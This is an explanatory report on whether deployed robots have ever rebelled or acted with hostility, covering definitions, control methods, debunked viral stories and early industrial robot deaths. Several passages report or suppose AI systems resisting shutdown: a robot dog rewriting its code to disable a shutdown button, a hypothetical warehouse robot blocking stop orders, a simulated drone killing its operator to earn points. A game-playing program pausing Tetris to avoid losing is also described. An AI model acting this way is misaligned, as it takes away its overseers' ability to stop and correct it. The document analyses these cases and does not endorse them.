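# Whether robots in use have rebelled or acted with hostility, or have only malfunctioned

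## Robots in use, how they are controlled, and the words for what goes wrong

A robot is a machine that senses, computes and moves with some independence, though roboticists disagree about exactly which machines qualify. Robots have worked in factories since the early 1960s, and some have killed or injured people near them. People still disagree about whether any robot in ordinary use has rebelled against people or acted with hostility towards them, or whether every such event resulted from malfunction, accident or misuse.

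The events in dispute can differ greatly. Layne (2023) recounts in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* that in 1979 a robot arm that fetched parts at an American car plant struck and killed a worker, then kept working. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a laboratory trial in which a robot dog sometimes altered its own code so that a shutdown button would not switch it off. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, was choosing the dog's actions and could see the button through a camera. A typical factory arm, by contrast, moves through stored positions and has no information about anyone standing in its way.

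### What counts as a robot

Engineers take their vocabulary from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. The standard in force, ISO (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. Autonomy here means the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. ISO does not specify how much autonomy a robot must have, but it classifies a manipulator that a person steers from a distance as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. The draft of the next edition, ISO (2025), which ISO has sent to its members for comment, keeps both the definition and this distinction.

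American safety officials use a much broader definition. *Robotics in the Workplace*, from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, counts as robots all machines or automated technologies that can perform a series of actions, and its examples range from drones to powered exoskeletons. Read literally, that includes washing machines. But when Robohub's *Why is it so difficult to define ‘robot’?* (2016) polled its readers, 79% of the 78 who replied said that a washing machine is not a robot, while 89% accepted the Roomba vacuum cleaner as one and 92% accepted the industrial arm.

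"Robot" is hard to define partly because its meaning has changed with the technology. One roboticist, who often said in the 1980s that a "smart" washing machine would meet the definition, told Serious Science of having second thoughts once smart appliances were common. In the Robohub discussion, Andra Keay called "robot" more a marketing term than a technical one, and half-joked that it means anything that doesn't work well yet, because once the thing works, people call it a vacuum cleaner or a car. Alan Winfield, in the same discussion, thought that regulators would still need precise definitions, one for each field.

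This makes accidents harder to count. The American register of fatal work injuries has no specific code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for keywords, including "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", and checked each case by hand. Other keywords could have produced a different total.

Industrial robots are easier to count than other robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a record 5 million were in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China.

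The federation reports sales of other kinds of robot, not the number in operation. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports 2025 sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots, almost 250,000 professional service robots (chiefly for transport, hospitality and cleaning) and about 7,000 full-size humanoids. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. The humanoid figure also excludes machines under 140 cm and those for research or entertainment, so it probably leaves out humanoids that dance at festivals. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) notes that many of the 7,000 do no productive work yet, and that research institutes and companies bought some of them to collect training data.

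Here, a deployed robot means one working or on public display among people. Palisade's robot dog was not deployed, so it is evidence only of what a deployed robot with similar software might do.

### Five ways of controlling a robot

A machine can aim at something only if something inside it represents that thing. To judge what a robot intended, we first need to know what its control system represents about people and their instructions. This varies considerably among the five common control arrangements.

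**Fixed program.** Most factory arms run what ISO calls a task program, a set of instructions for one specific job. A programmer often enters it by guiding the arm through the required positions, by hand or with a hand-held control unit, and the arm then repeats them. A person's presence affects the program only through signals, such as those sent when someone opens a gate or breaks a light beam. Such a signal can trigger a protective stop, which halts the motion but keeps the program's logic so that work can restart easily. Without a signal, the program runs the same way whether or not someone is in the cell. Mobile robots have somewhat more information, but it doesn't necessarily distinguish people from other obstacles. ISO defines an obstacle as a static or moving object or feature that obstructs the intended movement, which covers both a worker standing in an aisle and a pallet.

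**Feedback controller.** A controller turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drive the joints of a Unitree G1 humanoid with a common type, the proportional-derivative or PD controller:

$$\tau = K_p(a - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here *a* is the target angle of a joint, *q* its actual angle, *q̇* its speed and *τ* the turning force that the motor applies. *K_p* sets how stiff the joint is and *K_d* how strongly it damps movement. If the stiffness is 100 newton-metres per radian and somebody holds the robot's elbow still, 0.2 radians from its target, the motor pushes back with 20 newton-metres. If the person forces the elbow out to 0.4 radians, the motor pushes back with 40. It would push just as hard if a shelf were blocking the elbow.

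Engineers say a robot resists a push in the same sense that a spring does, but readers could mistake the word for a sign of hostility. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports that a humanoid "successfully rejected manual pushes", which means only that it kept its balance.

**Learned movement policy.** The controller may take its target joint angles from a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation. In Shi and colleagues' system, the network outputs 29 joint targets 50 times a second, and the PD controller runs 200 times a second. At each step the network receives 92 numbers: the torso's rate of rotation, the pelvis's tilt, the position and speed of every joint, and the network's own last output. It also uses the last ten steps to estimate some extra quantities that the simulator supplied during training.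 It receives no camera images or words, so a shove from a person registers only as a change in tilt and joint angles.

The scoring used to train this network is just as narrow. It penalises hard contact on the robot's body, above all on the head, torso and pelvis, along with excessive motor force and jerky movement, and no term refers to a person. Under these penalties, the robot learned to form a triangle with its arms as it falls, which spreads the impact. "Self-protective" in the paper's title describes this behaviour. Learned behaviour can also surprise designers without anything like intent behind it. When Shi and colleagues tried rewarding the robot directly for bracing with its arms, the policy rammed the arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real machine's joints.

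Other recent humanoid policies are similar. The policy in *Blind Dexterity* (2026) handles objects such as suitcases using only body sensors; the simulator's data on the object's position went to a separate network used only in training. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), researchers pushed and dragged a G1 while it replayed recorded motions, and it kept or recovered its balance and continued. A passer-by could easily think the robot was struggling with its handlers. None of this necessarily applies to a policy that takes camera images, because such a policy might learn to represent people in some form, and one would have to examine it to find out.

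**Language model choosing the actions.** A language model can represent people and instructions as such, including an order to stop, the person who gave it and the effect of obeying it on an unfinished task. Palisade's model received pictures from the robot dog's camera and issued movement commands, while ordinary controllers moved the legs. *FRoM-W1* (2026) describes a similar split for humanoids, in which one model turns a written instruction into a whole-body motion and a separate learned controller makes the robot carry out that motion.

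A robot controlled by a model can also fail to comply with an order without anything having broken. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an order in the model's instructions as "only another consideration the model weighs". But the model's output has no effect until another program executes it, so people can still limit what the robot does by limiting what that program may carry out. A model can also represent a person without intending anything towards them, and researchers have proposed formal tests for this difference.

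In **teleoperation**, a human at a remote site controls the robot's motion in real time, as in bomb disposal and some surgery. The robot needs no internal representation of people, because the operator supplies the purpose. Onlookers often cannot see the operator, even though teleoperation is common in the robots that look most independent. Current humanoid applications often require it, according to the federation's release on service robots. ISO's draft also describes a semi-autonomous mode in which the robot's program may override the operator's input, for instance to avoid a collision, so a robot that disregards its operator may be working as designed.

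Real robots combine these methods of control. A language model may choose the task, a learned policy may choose the movement, and a PD controller may set the forces, with an operator ready to take over. When such a robot kicks someone, an observer can't tell from the movement alone which of these caused it.

### Six words for what goes wrong

A wheeled warehouse robot might carry bins to packing stations, using a laser scanner to slow down near people and a language model to plan its deliveries.

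| Term | Meaning | The warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The machine fails to do what its makers built it to do | A wheel sensor breaks, and the robot rolls past its stopping mark into a rack |
| Accident | Harm that nobody intended | A packer reaches under the scanner's beam for a dropped label just as the next delivery falls due; the robot sets off on schedule and breaks her wrist |
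| Misuse | A person directs or alters the machine so that it does harm or breaks its rules of use | A supervisor disables the scanner to speed up deliveries, and the robot hits a packer at full speed |
| Resistance | The machine acts to keep people from stopping or redirecting it, because that serves a goal it is pursuing | A stop order arrives with two bins still to deliver, and the language model blocks it until both have arrived |
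| Rebellion | Resistance that rejects the authority of the people in charge, and not merely one of their instructions | The language model shuts out every order from the staff, even those that would delay nothing, on the ground that they have no right to command it |
| Hostility | Harm to a person is what the machine aims at, and not a side effect of something else | The robot leaves its route to ram one packer and follows him when he steps aside, though no delivery gains by it |

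The categories overlap. The robot that broke the packer's wrist was working as built, so this was an accident but not a malfunction. Layne lists a real death that happened in a similar way, when a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was clearing debris from it. Layne says this happened because nobody had properly shut off or locked out the power. The broken wheel sensor was a malfunction that hurt no one. The supervisor who disabled the scanner wanted faster deliveries and did not intend to injure the packer, so that event was both misuse and an accident.

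Resistance and malfunction are harder to tell apart. *The Law of Stop* points out that when a model's output blocks a shutdown, the program that executes the output is operating as designed. The warehouse's owner could also be right to say that the robot has failed, since it was built to stop on command and did not. Resistance differs from other failures in how it comes about. A frozen computer also fails to stop when ordered, but it isn't pursuing anything. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a shutdown test for software agents, scores the two separately. A reply that defers or rejects the stop, or carries on with the task, counts as non-compliance, while an empty or garbled reply counts as "no decision".

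A language model can also resist shutdown without a wish to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a software environment in which a model had resisted shutdown, and traced the behaviour to a misguided attempt to finish what it treated as its main goal. The resistance stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.

Rebellion by definition includes resistance, but a robot can be hostile without resisting or rebelling. If the supervisor ordered the robot to ram a packer and the language model adopted that as its aim, the robot would be hostile but obedient, and the order would be misuse. A robot that shut out all orders and then stood still would be rebelling without harming anyone.

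People disagree about how to interpret incidents involving robots. According to some newspapers and viral posts, robots have turned on people. Safety agencies and engineers mostly hold that the deaths and injuries were accidents. Others hold people responsible for misusing robots, controlling them from out of sight or staging the events. Some AI researchers argue that a machine can resist people in pursuit of a goal without any ill will toward them.

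## The claim that robots have turned on people

The claim is most persuasive in stories where a robot did something its operators had told it not to do, the act targeted a particular person, and the makers could not explain it at first. Disobedience suggests the robot wasn't just carrying out an order, a human target suggests the movement wasn't random, and the makers' puzzlement suggests there was no obvious fault.

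These features would not prove that a robot had turned on people. A broken machine also fails to respond to commands. Onlookers tend to see purpose in movements that have none, and some headlines about factory deaths describe an "attack" on a worker who was standing in the path of an arm. Makers may be unable to explain a fault until they have taken the machine apart. But an incident with all three features would deserve a serious investigation, so the famous incidents are worth checking for them.

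### The plot before the machines

The word "robot" comes from a play about a revolt. According to the Science Museum's *The Mechanical Man at Olympia Circus*, a note on a 1934 press photograph, it derives from the Czech *robota*, compulsory labour, and first appeared in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*) in 1921. In the play, a factory mass-produces artificial workers, who rise up and kill nearly all of humanity. These workers are closer to biotechnology than to machines in the usual sense, as Ptak (2016) points out in a post about a metal robot that the *Illustrated London News* pictured in August 1932.

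Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, later called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex". He thought the fear irrational, and he gave his fictional robots built-in rules against harming people. American editorial writers were comparing a real machine, Alpha, the robot in the *Illustrated London News*, with Frankenstein's creature several years before Asimov published anything.

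### Alpha and Harry May

Harry May of London built Alpha, a metal figure over six feet tall. It appeared at the London Radio Exhibition of 1932 as a publicity stunt for Mullard, a maker of radio valves, according to Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot (1932)*. On command, it moved its arms, answered questions and fired a revolver.

That autumn, newspapers across the United States reported that Alpha had shot its inventor at a demonstration in Brighton. Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)* retells the version that most of them ran. In that version, May put a gun in the seated robot's hand and crossed the room to set up a target. The robot rose without an order, stepped forward and raised the pistol. May shouted at it to drop the gun and sit down, but it fired, and the bullet shattered bones in the hand he had raised to shield himself. When he repeated the order, it obeyed. May supposedly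 said afterwards, "I always had a feeling that Alpha would turn on me some day," and added that he couldn't understand why it had fired before his signal.

This version, in which the robot disobeys an order and targets a person, is almost certainly false. The King Country Chronicle's *Shot by Robot* (1932), a short report in a New Zealand newspaper, describes an accident. May was loading a blank cartridge in front of a large audience when the gun went off. His hand was near a hole in the barrel that let gas escape, and he was severely burned. There was no bullet, and the robot had not been given an order. Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011) also concludes that the gun went off by accident, though it calls the burn minor and says that May was placing the gun in the robot's hand at the time. Gizmodo found the less dramatic account in only one newspaper.

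According to the New Zealand report, Alpha's loudspeaker also warned May, "Mind, or I will blow your hand off," whenever he loaded the gun, as part of the act. The line was playing when the gun fired. The audience would have heard a robot threaten a man and then seen it apparently carry out the threat, which could easily have started the legend.

Alpha probably could not have taken the step forward either. When May brought it to Macy's department store in New York in 1934, Time's *Science* column described a figure whose feet were bolted to a platform and whose wires ran to large control cabinets behind a curtain. It "stood up" by pivoting at the knees and waist. May had upgraded it since 1932, so the earlier version was probably no more mobile. The story of his injury had also become more severe by then. In the new version, the shot took the skin off his arm from wrist to elbow.

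May told Time that the robot Alpha responded to the pattern of rising and falling pitch in a spoken phrase. A circuit built around an oscillograph, a device that traces sound as a jagged line, detected the changes in pitch from one word to the next, however high or low the speaker's voice was. Each recognised pattern closed a particular set of relays, which either started a motor or played one of 20 or 30 answers recorded on wax cylinders. On this account, Alpha could answer "How many days in the week?" but not "A week has how many days?"

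Buckley (2013), in *Alpha*, part of an online history of robots, doubts nearly all of this. He calls the explanation showman's jargon and thinks a hidden assistant almost certainly switched the motors on and off, and either spoke into a microphone or started the right cylinder. He argues that home-built speech recognition was still unreliable decades later, but a 1934 newsreel shows Alpha responding to ordinary speech that sounds unrehearsed. A photograph of the inside of Alpha's chest seems to show two electric motors, one for each arm, and a pair of coils that he takes to be clutches or brakes to stop the arms from crashing down.

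Buckley's case is circumstantial, but it is the more believable one. If he is right, Alpha was a teleoperated stage prop, and ISO's present definition would not count it as a robot. The early shot could have come from the assistant throwing a switch too soon, a stray sound closing the wrong relay, or the gun going off while May was handling it. None of these explanations requires the machine to have had any internal representation of May. May was not a neutral witness. He suggested that somebody in the audience had said something that affected the mechanism, an explanation that advertised his voice control. He also promised to continue the demonstrations, because stopping would make it look as if Alpha had become his master.

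May told Time that Alpha also once lowered its arm without warning and hit an assistant on the shoulder, bruising him badly enough to put him in hospital. If Buckley has identified the coils correctly, a brake that failed to hold would explain this too.

Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)* reprints an editorial from the *Ruston Daily Leader* in Louisiana, dated 27 September 1932, that treated the shooting as fact. The editorial said, "A robot has shot its master," and claimed that life had imitated art. It compared the event with *Frankenstein*, wrongly remembering Shelley's creature as a mechanical man, and suggested that steel monsters with "no brain or heart" had replaced ghosts as the thing that gave readers chills. The next day an Ohio newspaper ran an editorial by Bruce Catton. The passage Slate quotes from it matches the Louisiana text almost word for word, so the two papers probably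 used one syndicated piece. A story that ran in dozens of newspapers may therefore rest on very few original reports. In October the *Salt Lake Tribune* published an article that discussed at length how recent science fiction about robots was coming true. Gizmodo's *The "true story" of a robot who shot his creator in 1932* interprets that article as a mixture of fact and fiction.

Slate and Gizmodo both link the story's success to fear of losing work to machines. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians spent more than $500,000 opposing recorded music in theatres, with advertisements that depicted it as a menacing robot. American unemployment reached nearly 25% by 1933, and Gizmodo Australia, citing the writer Virginia Postrel, reports that by the end of the Depression about a quarter of jobless Americans blamed automation for their unemployment. But the Louisiana editorial never mentions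 unemployment. It says machinery has changed life for everyone, from wage-earners and farmers to politicians and schoolmasters. Anxiety about jobs probably made readers more receptive to the story, though nobody has direct evidence of why they believed it.

Alpha's case combines a staged show, a real accident and an invented attack. The later claims are easier to sort because each is mainly invented, staged, hypothetical, or real but misdescribed.

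### Invented: the factory clip and the dead scientists

In May 2023 an Instagram post showed what looked like security footage from a warehouse or factory. Two robots are moving boxes when one lets a box fall off the conveyor belt. The other smashes the belt until sparks fly. A worker raises his hands as if to calm it, and the robot throws a box at him, knocking him down. In the onscreen text, the second robot "gets 'angry'" and "attacks worker!"

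O'Rourke (2023) checked the clip for PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, in *Are we seeing a machine uprising?* She used a TikTok handle visible in the video to find the original, which Luke Pilgrim had posted in January 2022. Pilgrim co-owns Sozo Bear Films, a company in Georgia that makes short science fiction and horror films. When a viewer asked about the animation, his account replied that the company had made it in Blender, a 3D animation program. Pilgrim had not hidden that the clip was animated, and commenters on his post praised the editing. The false claim began when somebody else reposted the clip as security footage.

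In February 2018 Linda Moulton Howe, who studies UFOs, told an audience at an expo that robots had killed 29 people at a laboratory in Japan. Her source was an anonymous former US Marine who had supposedly done contract work with the CIA. PolitiFact found that her account did not identify the dead or the laboratory, and it found no reputable report of the event in news archives. An official at the Japanese economy ministry's robotics office told Reuters that, as far as the ministry knew, the story had no factual basis. Fact-checkers have rejected the story repeatedly since 2018, but one version on Facebook collected nearly 5,000 shares. Twenty-nine deaths in one laboratory would leave bereaved families, police files and extensive press coverage, so the lack of any such trace counts heavily against the story.

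People no longer need a film company to produce convincing fake footage. In February 2026, the German broadcaster DW examined a widely shared video of humanoid soldiers at shooting practice and concluded that it was AI-generated. One of the posts presenting it as a real test had more than 1.5 million views.

### Staged: Erbai

A surveillance clip that spread in China in late 2024 shows a small white robot called Erbai rolling up to a row of larger robots in a dark exhibition hall. Feng reports their conversation in *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears*. Erbai asks one of the robots whether it is working overtime, and it replies that they never get off work. Erbai asks whether it will go home, and it says it has no home. Erbai then tells the larger robot to come home with it, and about a dozen machines follow.

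Many viewers at first thought the clip was a hoax. Deccan Herald's *AI robot kidnaps 12 bots from showroom in China* reports that the Shanghai company that owned the larger robots then confirmed that Erbai had "kidnapped" them, and said Erbai had gained access to their internal operating protocol and related permissions. But Erbai's manufacturer explained that the scene was a test, and that people had ordered Erbai to persuade the other robots to leave.

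Gulf News' *Caught on video* reports that the companies denied scripting or staging the event, but also that the manufacturer had asked the Shanghai company beforehand whether it would allow the abduction, and the company had agreed. The article names Unitree Robotics as Erbai's maker, while Feng names a start-up called Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology, which is more likely to be correct because it fits the robot's name.

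These disagreements matter less than they seem to, because even if a language model produced Erbai's lines on the night, people had still chosen the goal, arranged the meeting and provided access to the other robots. The larger machines moved when they received the command "go home" from a source they had been set up to accept. The event would have been different if Erbai had obtained the access without anyone's permission, or had continued after its owners told it to stop. The two companies, which both benefited from the attention, describe neither in their statements. At most, the clip shows that one robot can pass commands to others once somebody has given it the means, which is relevant to anyone responsible for the security of a fleet of robots.

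### Real but misdescribed: the robot "suicide" in Gumi

In June 2024 a robot working for the city council of Gumi, in South Korea, ended up broken at the bottom of a two-metre staircase. International headlines called it a suicide. The Star's *South Korea administrative robot defunct after apparent suicide* (2024), a report credited to the news agency AFP, opens with the robot "throwing itself" down the stairs. In the same report, a council official said more cautiously that the robot had apparently fallen, that witnesses had seen it "circling in one spot as if something was there", and that the council was still investigating the cause.

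The talk of suicide came largely from social media. Xataka On's *A South Korean Local Government Hired an AI Robot for Administrative Tasks*, drawing on the South Korean broadcaster YTN, quotes users who called it the country's first robot suicide, prayed for the scrap metal to rest in peace, or said overwork is frightening. Some of these comments were plainly jokes, and the one about overwork was as much about South Korean offices as about the robot. Headlines then repeated the joke without its humorous tone.

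The robot was rented from Bear Robotics and used mainly for transport. To kill itself, it would have needed some representation of its own destruction and would have had to choose the stairs to bring that about, and nothing in the reports suggests either. It might also have circled because a sensor detected an obstacle that wasn't there, or because it had lost track of its position on its map. The council had not confirmed any explanation at the time of the report, so it is too early to call the fall a malfunction. It was an accident rather than a malfunction if the sensors were working normally and the robot's route simply took it too close to an unguarded staircase.

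Even if the sensational version were true, the robot would not have rebelled or acted with hostility. As far as the reports show, nobody had ordered it to stay off the stairs, and it wasn't moving towards anyone. The safety problem was that the falling robot could have hurt someone, as Xataka On notes.

### Hypothetical: the drone that killed its operator

The story with the most respectable source is about a US Air Force drone. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) quotes his account. Hamilton said "We were training it in simulation" to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and the drone earned points for each one. According to him, the operator sometimes told it not to strike, so it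 killed the operator for preventing it from earning points. When the trainers penalised that, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

The society's write-up, which Willison (2023) preserves, described this as "one simulated test", so journalists who repeated it were relying on a published account of a senior officer's words. Posts on social media often left out that the test was simulated or embellished the account. In *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, Tuquero (2023) examined an Instagram video that described the drone as having "a mind of its own".

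*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that the society added a correction within days, on 2 June. It said that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had conducted no such simulation. Full Fact could not independently verify which simulations the Air Force had run, and it did not know who had devised the thought experiment. But the only source for the event had withdrawn the claim, leaving no evidence that it had happened.

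The story also has a gap in its logic. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each missile site, finds ten sites, and has an operator who forbids three of the strikes. It earns 70 points with the operator alive. If the operator is dead from the start, it earns 100 when silence counts as permission to fire, but nothing when every strike needs a human's approval. According to the society's write-up, the human gave the final "go/no go", which suggests that strikes needed approval. If so, killing the operator or cutting the link to the operator would have left the drone unable to earn points. The simulation would also have had to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy, and the drone would have had to learn during training that destroying them removed the vetoes.

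In Hamilton's account, the drone killed its operator as a means to another end, not out of hostility, and would have left a more permissive operator alone. This report classes that as resistance. Headlines about a drone that "turned on" its human team missed Hamilton's point.

The experts DefenseScoop interviewed disagreed about how seriously to take the scenario. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think it could have happened as described, and said the military's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security found it a good thought experiment, because trained systems do surprising things. He said this usually happens because a system takes its instructions literally or finds a loophole in its scoring, and rarely because it understands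 its situation and turns on its controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. When Hamilton withdrew the story, he maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the result was "a plausible outcome".

Shanahan and Hamilton could both be right, because Shanahan was talking about what would get through military testing in 2023 and Hamilton about what a badly designed scoring rule might produce. Withdrawing the story settles neither question. It removes one supposed example of a robot turning on people, and tracing the factory clip to an animation studio removes another, but removing examples can't show that a robot could never resist its operators.

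These stories are also not a fair sample of what robots do. They spread because they involved guns, escapes and deaths. A warehouse robot that blocked a stop order until it had delivered its last two bins would be much better evidence of resistance than any of them, but the incident might appear only in a maintenance log.

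## The view that robot deaths and injuries are accidents

Workplace death registers are less selective than viral stories, because officials record a death whether or not it is dramatic. The safety officials and engineers who study these deaths mostly conclude that the robots had no aims regarding people. In their view, somebody was in the way of a machine that was carrying out its programmed movements or, less often, had broken down. Some philosophers add that headlines such as "robot kills worker" mislead readers by suggesting that the robot acted on purpose.

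In 2015, a young contractor at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, was helping to install a stationary robot when it pressed him against a metal plate, and he died of his injuries. News outlets around the world ran headlines saying that a robot had killed a man. Ron Chrisley and Blay Whitby, who both worked on the philosophy of AI at the University of Sussex, objected. Chrisley thought the wording misleading because the robots of the time had no real intentions. Whitby compared the death to that of a machine operator crushed after failing to use a safety guard.

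Like "avalanche kills skier", the headline "robot kills worker" can be true without implying a motive. Nobody infers a motive from the avalanche headline, but readers who know stories of robot revolts, such as *R.U.R.*, are more likely to infer one from the robot headline. The title of International Business Times UK's *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man then Kept Working Over Him*, a 2026 anniversary article about the first known robot death, also fits the facts but makes the machine sound callous. A machine with no information about the man would also have kept working.

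The philosophers' objection therefore depends on how the machines work. Most factory arms run a fixed program. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) points out that such an arm swings to its end position regardless of what is in the way, unless designers add safety devices. Three early deaths are documented well enough to compare with this description.

### Three early deaths

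Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant stored castings in tall racks, and one-ton carts with mechanical arms fetched them automatically. On 25 January 1979 the system was giving wrong stock counts or, by another account, working too slowly, so Williams climbed into the racks to get parts by hand. A cart that was still retrieving castings struck him from behind, killed him and kept working. Layne notes that half an hour passed before anyone found him.

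Nothing stopped the carts when a person entered the racks. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that Williams's family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, claiming that the robot had no safety mechanisms and made no warning noise. A jury awarded them $10 million. Litton argued that Ford should have trained Williams and shut the system down before letting him into the racks. Safeguards from either company would probably have saved him.

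Kenji Urada was a 37-year-old maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. On 4 July 1981, he went to deal with a fault, and a robot arm pinned him against a neighbouring machine. Newspapers reported that he had jumped over a safety barrier and then started the robot by accident. Opening the barrier normally would have cut the power. Fujimori (藤森) writes in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots"), a report funded by the Japanese government, that Urada was servicing faulty equipment beside the robot when the arm pressed on his back and ruptured his internal organs.

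*Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a study by the labour ministry's industrial safety institute, describes what may be the same death, although it does not name the victim. A worker noticed a problem with a shaving machine, which trims metal parts, that worked in tandem with a robot. He switched off the link between the two, adjusted the machine by hand and switched the link back on. The robot's arm, which had been on standby behind him, extended fully and crushed him against the machine.

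If this was Urada, the robot was following its program when the link came back on. Its designers had provided nothing to keep the arm still while someone stood within reach, and a gate that cuts the power does not protect a worker who has gone over the fence. His colleagues reportedly did not know how to stop the machine. Fujimori explains that Japan had no specific rules for industrial robots at the time. In 1983 it began requiring employers to fence robots in or take equivalent precautions, to stop them for repairs in most circumstances, and to give special training to people who program or inspect them.

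In 1984, a die-casting operator in Michigan was fatally injured in an accident with a robot. The official accounts do not name him. He was 34, had 15 years' experience and had completed a week-long robotics course three weeks before the accident. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot took a casting out of a machine, dipped it in a tank to cool it and put it into a trimming press. The full cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute.

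A safety rail guarded part of the area. It had an interlocked gate, meant to stop the robot when someone opened the gate, but the rail left gaps of 32 and 19 inches (about 80 and 50 cm) beside the machinery. On 21 July the operator either climbed past the rail or walked through a gap. He had an air hose with him, so his colleagues thought he had gone in to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back of the turning robot pinned him against a steel pole.

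The company had installed the pole to block the arm if it moved erratically. Nobody had noticed that the back of the robot could trap a person against it. A colleague heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. He found the robot stalled but still pressing on the operator's chest. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, say the robot kept pressing because it had not finished its programmed path. Workers could not free him with the robot's hand-held control unit, but the director of manufacturing freed him with a unit from another robot. The operator died five days later.

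A complete fence would have made it much harder for the operator to get in. Software that reversed the robot when it met an obstruction might have saved him. Sanderson and colleagues report that one American manufacturer had already developed such a system. NIOSH thought that the operator's behaviour may have been the main cause, because co-workers had warned him not to go in while the robot was running. Even so, his employer replaced the rail with a fence that covered the gaps.

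### Why a restart looks like an attack

Sanderson and colleagues compared the die-casting death with four earlier ones in Japan. In all five, the robot struck the victim from behind and pushed or crushed him against another piece of equipment. A factory worker usually faces whatever he is trying to fix, which is often the machine the robot serves, so the robot is behind him. That position can explain the blows from behind, which would look like an ambush if a person had delivered them. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that even a slow arm can be deadly when it comes from a direction the worker isn't watching.

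The timing of the movement can also make it look deliberate. Kawaguchi and colleagues list seven reasons a robot may be standing still, including an emergency stop, a detected fault, the end of its program and a wait for some outside condition. A waiting robot can look switched off, but it is still in automatic mode and will move when the right signal arrives. A worker can trigger that signal by clearing the fault.

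In one of their cases, a worker saw a defective part on a conveyor while the loading robot was stationary. He climbed onto the conveyor and lifted the part out. The investigators think this tripped a limit switch, a small switch that detects whether something is in position. The arm started and pinned him to the conveyor by his back. It moved because the switch had changed state, and it would have moved the same way if a falling box had tripped the switch.

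The death involving a driverless forklift that Layne lists happened in a similar way. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes the accident, which took place at an American water-bottling company in 2015. The vehicle had stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected something in its path. A 45-year-old dock coordinator apparently tried to pull away a piece of plastic caught on the raised forks without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the forks, where the sensors could not detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed work as designed, and the forks came down and crushed him.

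Prolonged pressure is also misleading because a human attacker who keeps pressing after the victim has stopped moving seems determined to kill, while a robot arm may keep pressing because it has not reached its target position. The humanoid's elbow motor likewise pushes back whether a hand or a shelf is holding the elbow. In the die-casting death, the man was pressed by the back of the robot, which played no direct part in handling the castings. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) notes that people often assume this area is outside the danger zone.

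The dead operator had nicknamed his robot "Robby". Sanderson and colleagues worried that workers who treat a robot as a teammate may pay less attention to the danger. Such a worker might expect the robot to wait for him. NIOSH recommended that training courses stress the warning "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped".

### When the robot really does go wrong

Some robots have moved in ways that nobody programmed. Kawaguchi and colleagues reproduce a car factory's list of such cases. During a training session, one robot suddenly swung in a direction nobody had selected. An arm shot upwards when somebody shut off the hydraulic pressure at the end of a job, and another jumped up during normal work in summer. The factory reportedly had more than ten such movements a year. It traced them mainly to faulty valves, position sensors and circuit boards, and to operator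 mistakes.

Early robots were unreliable enough to make the accident view plausible. A 1981 trade-magazine survey cited by Kawaguchi and colleagues found that about 75% of the robots averaged less than 1,000 hours between failures, and 29% averaged less than 100. In another survey, roughly half of the 18 near misses collected resulted from faults in the robots themselves. The accident view therefore covers malfunctions as well as cases where people broke the rules.

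Wanda Holbrook, a factory worker in Michigan, was inspecting faulty machinery when a robot struck her head and killed her, according to Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*. Her widower blamed a design defect and the failure of several safety systems, although the case looks more like an attack than most. He alleged that the robot should not have been able to reach where she was working, and he sued the companies that made and installed the equipment.

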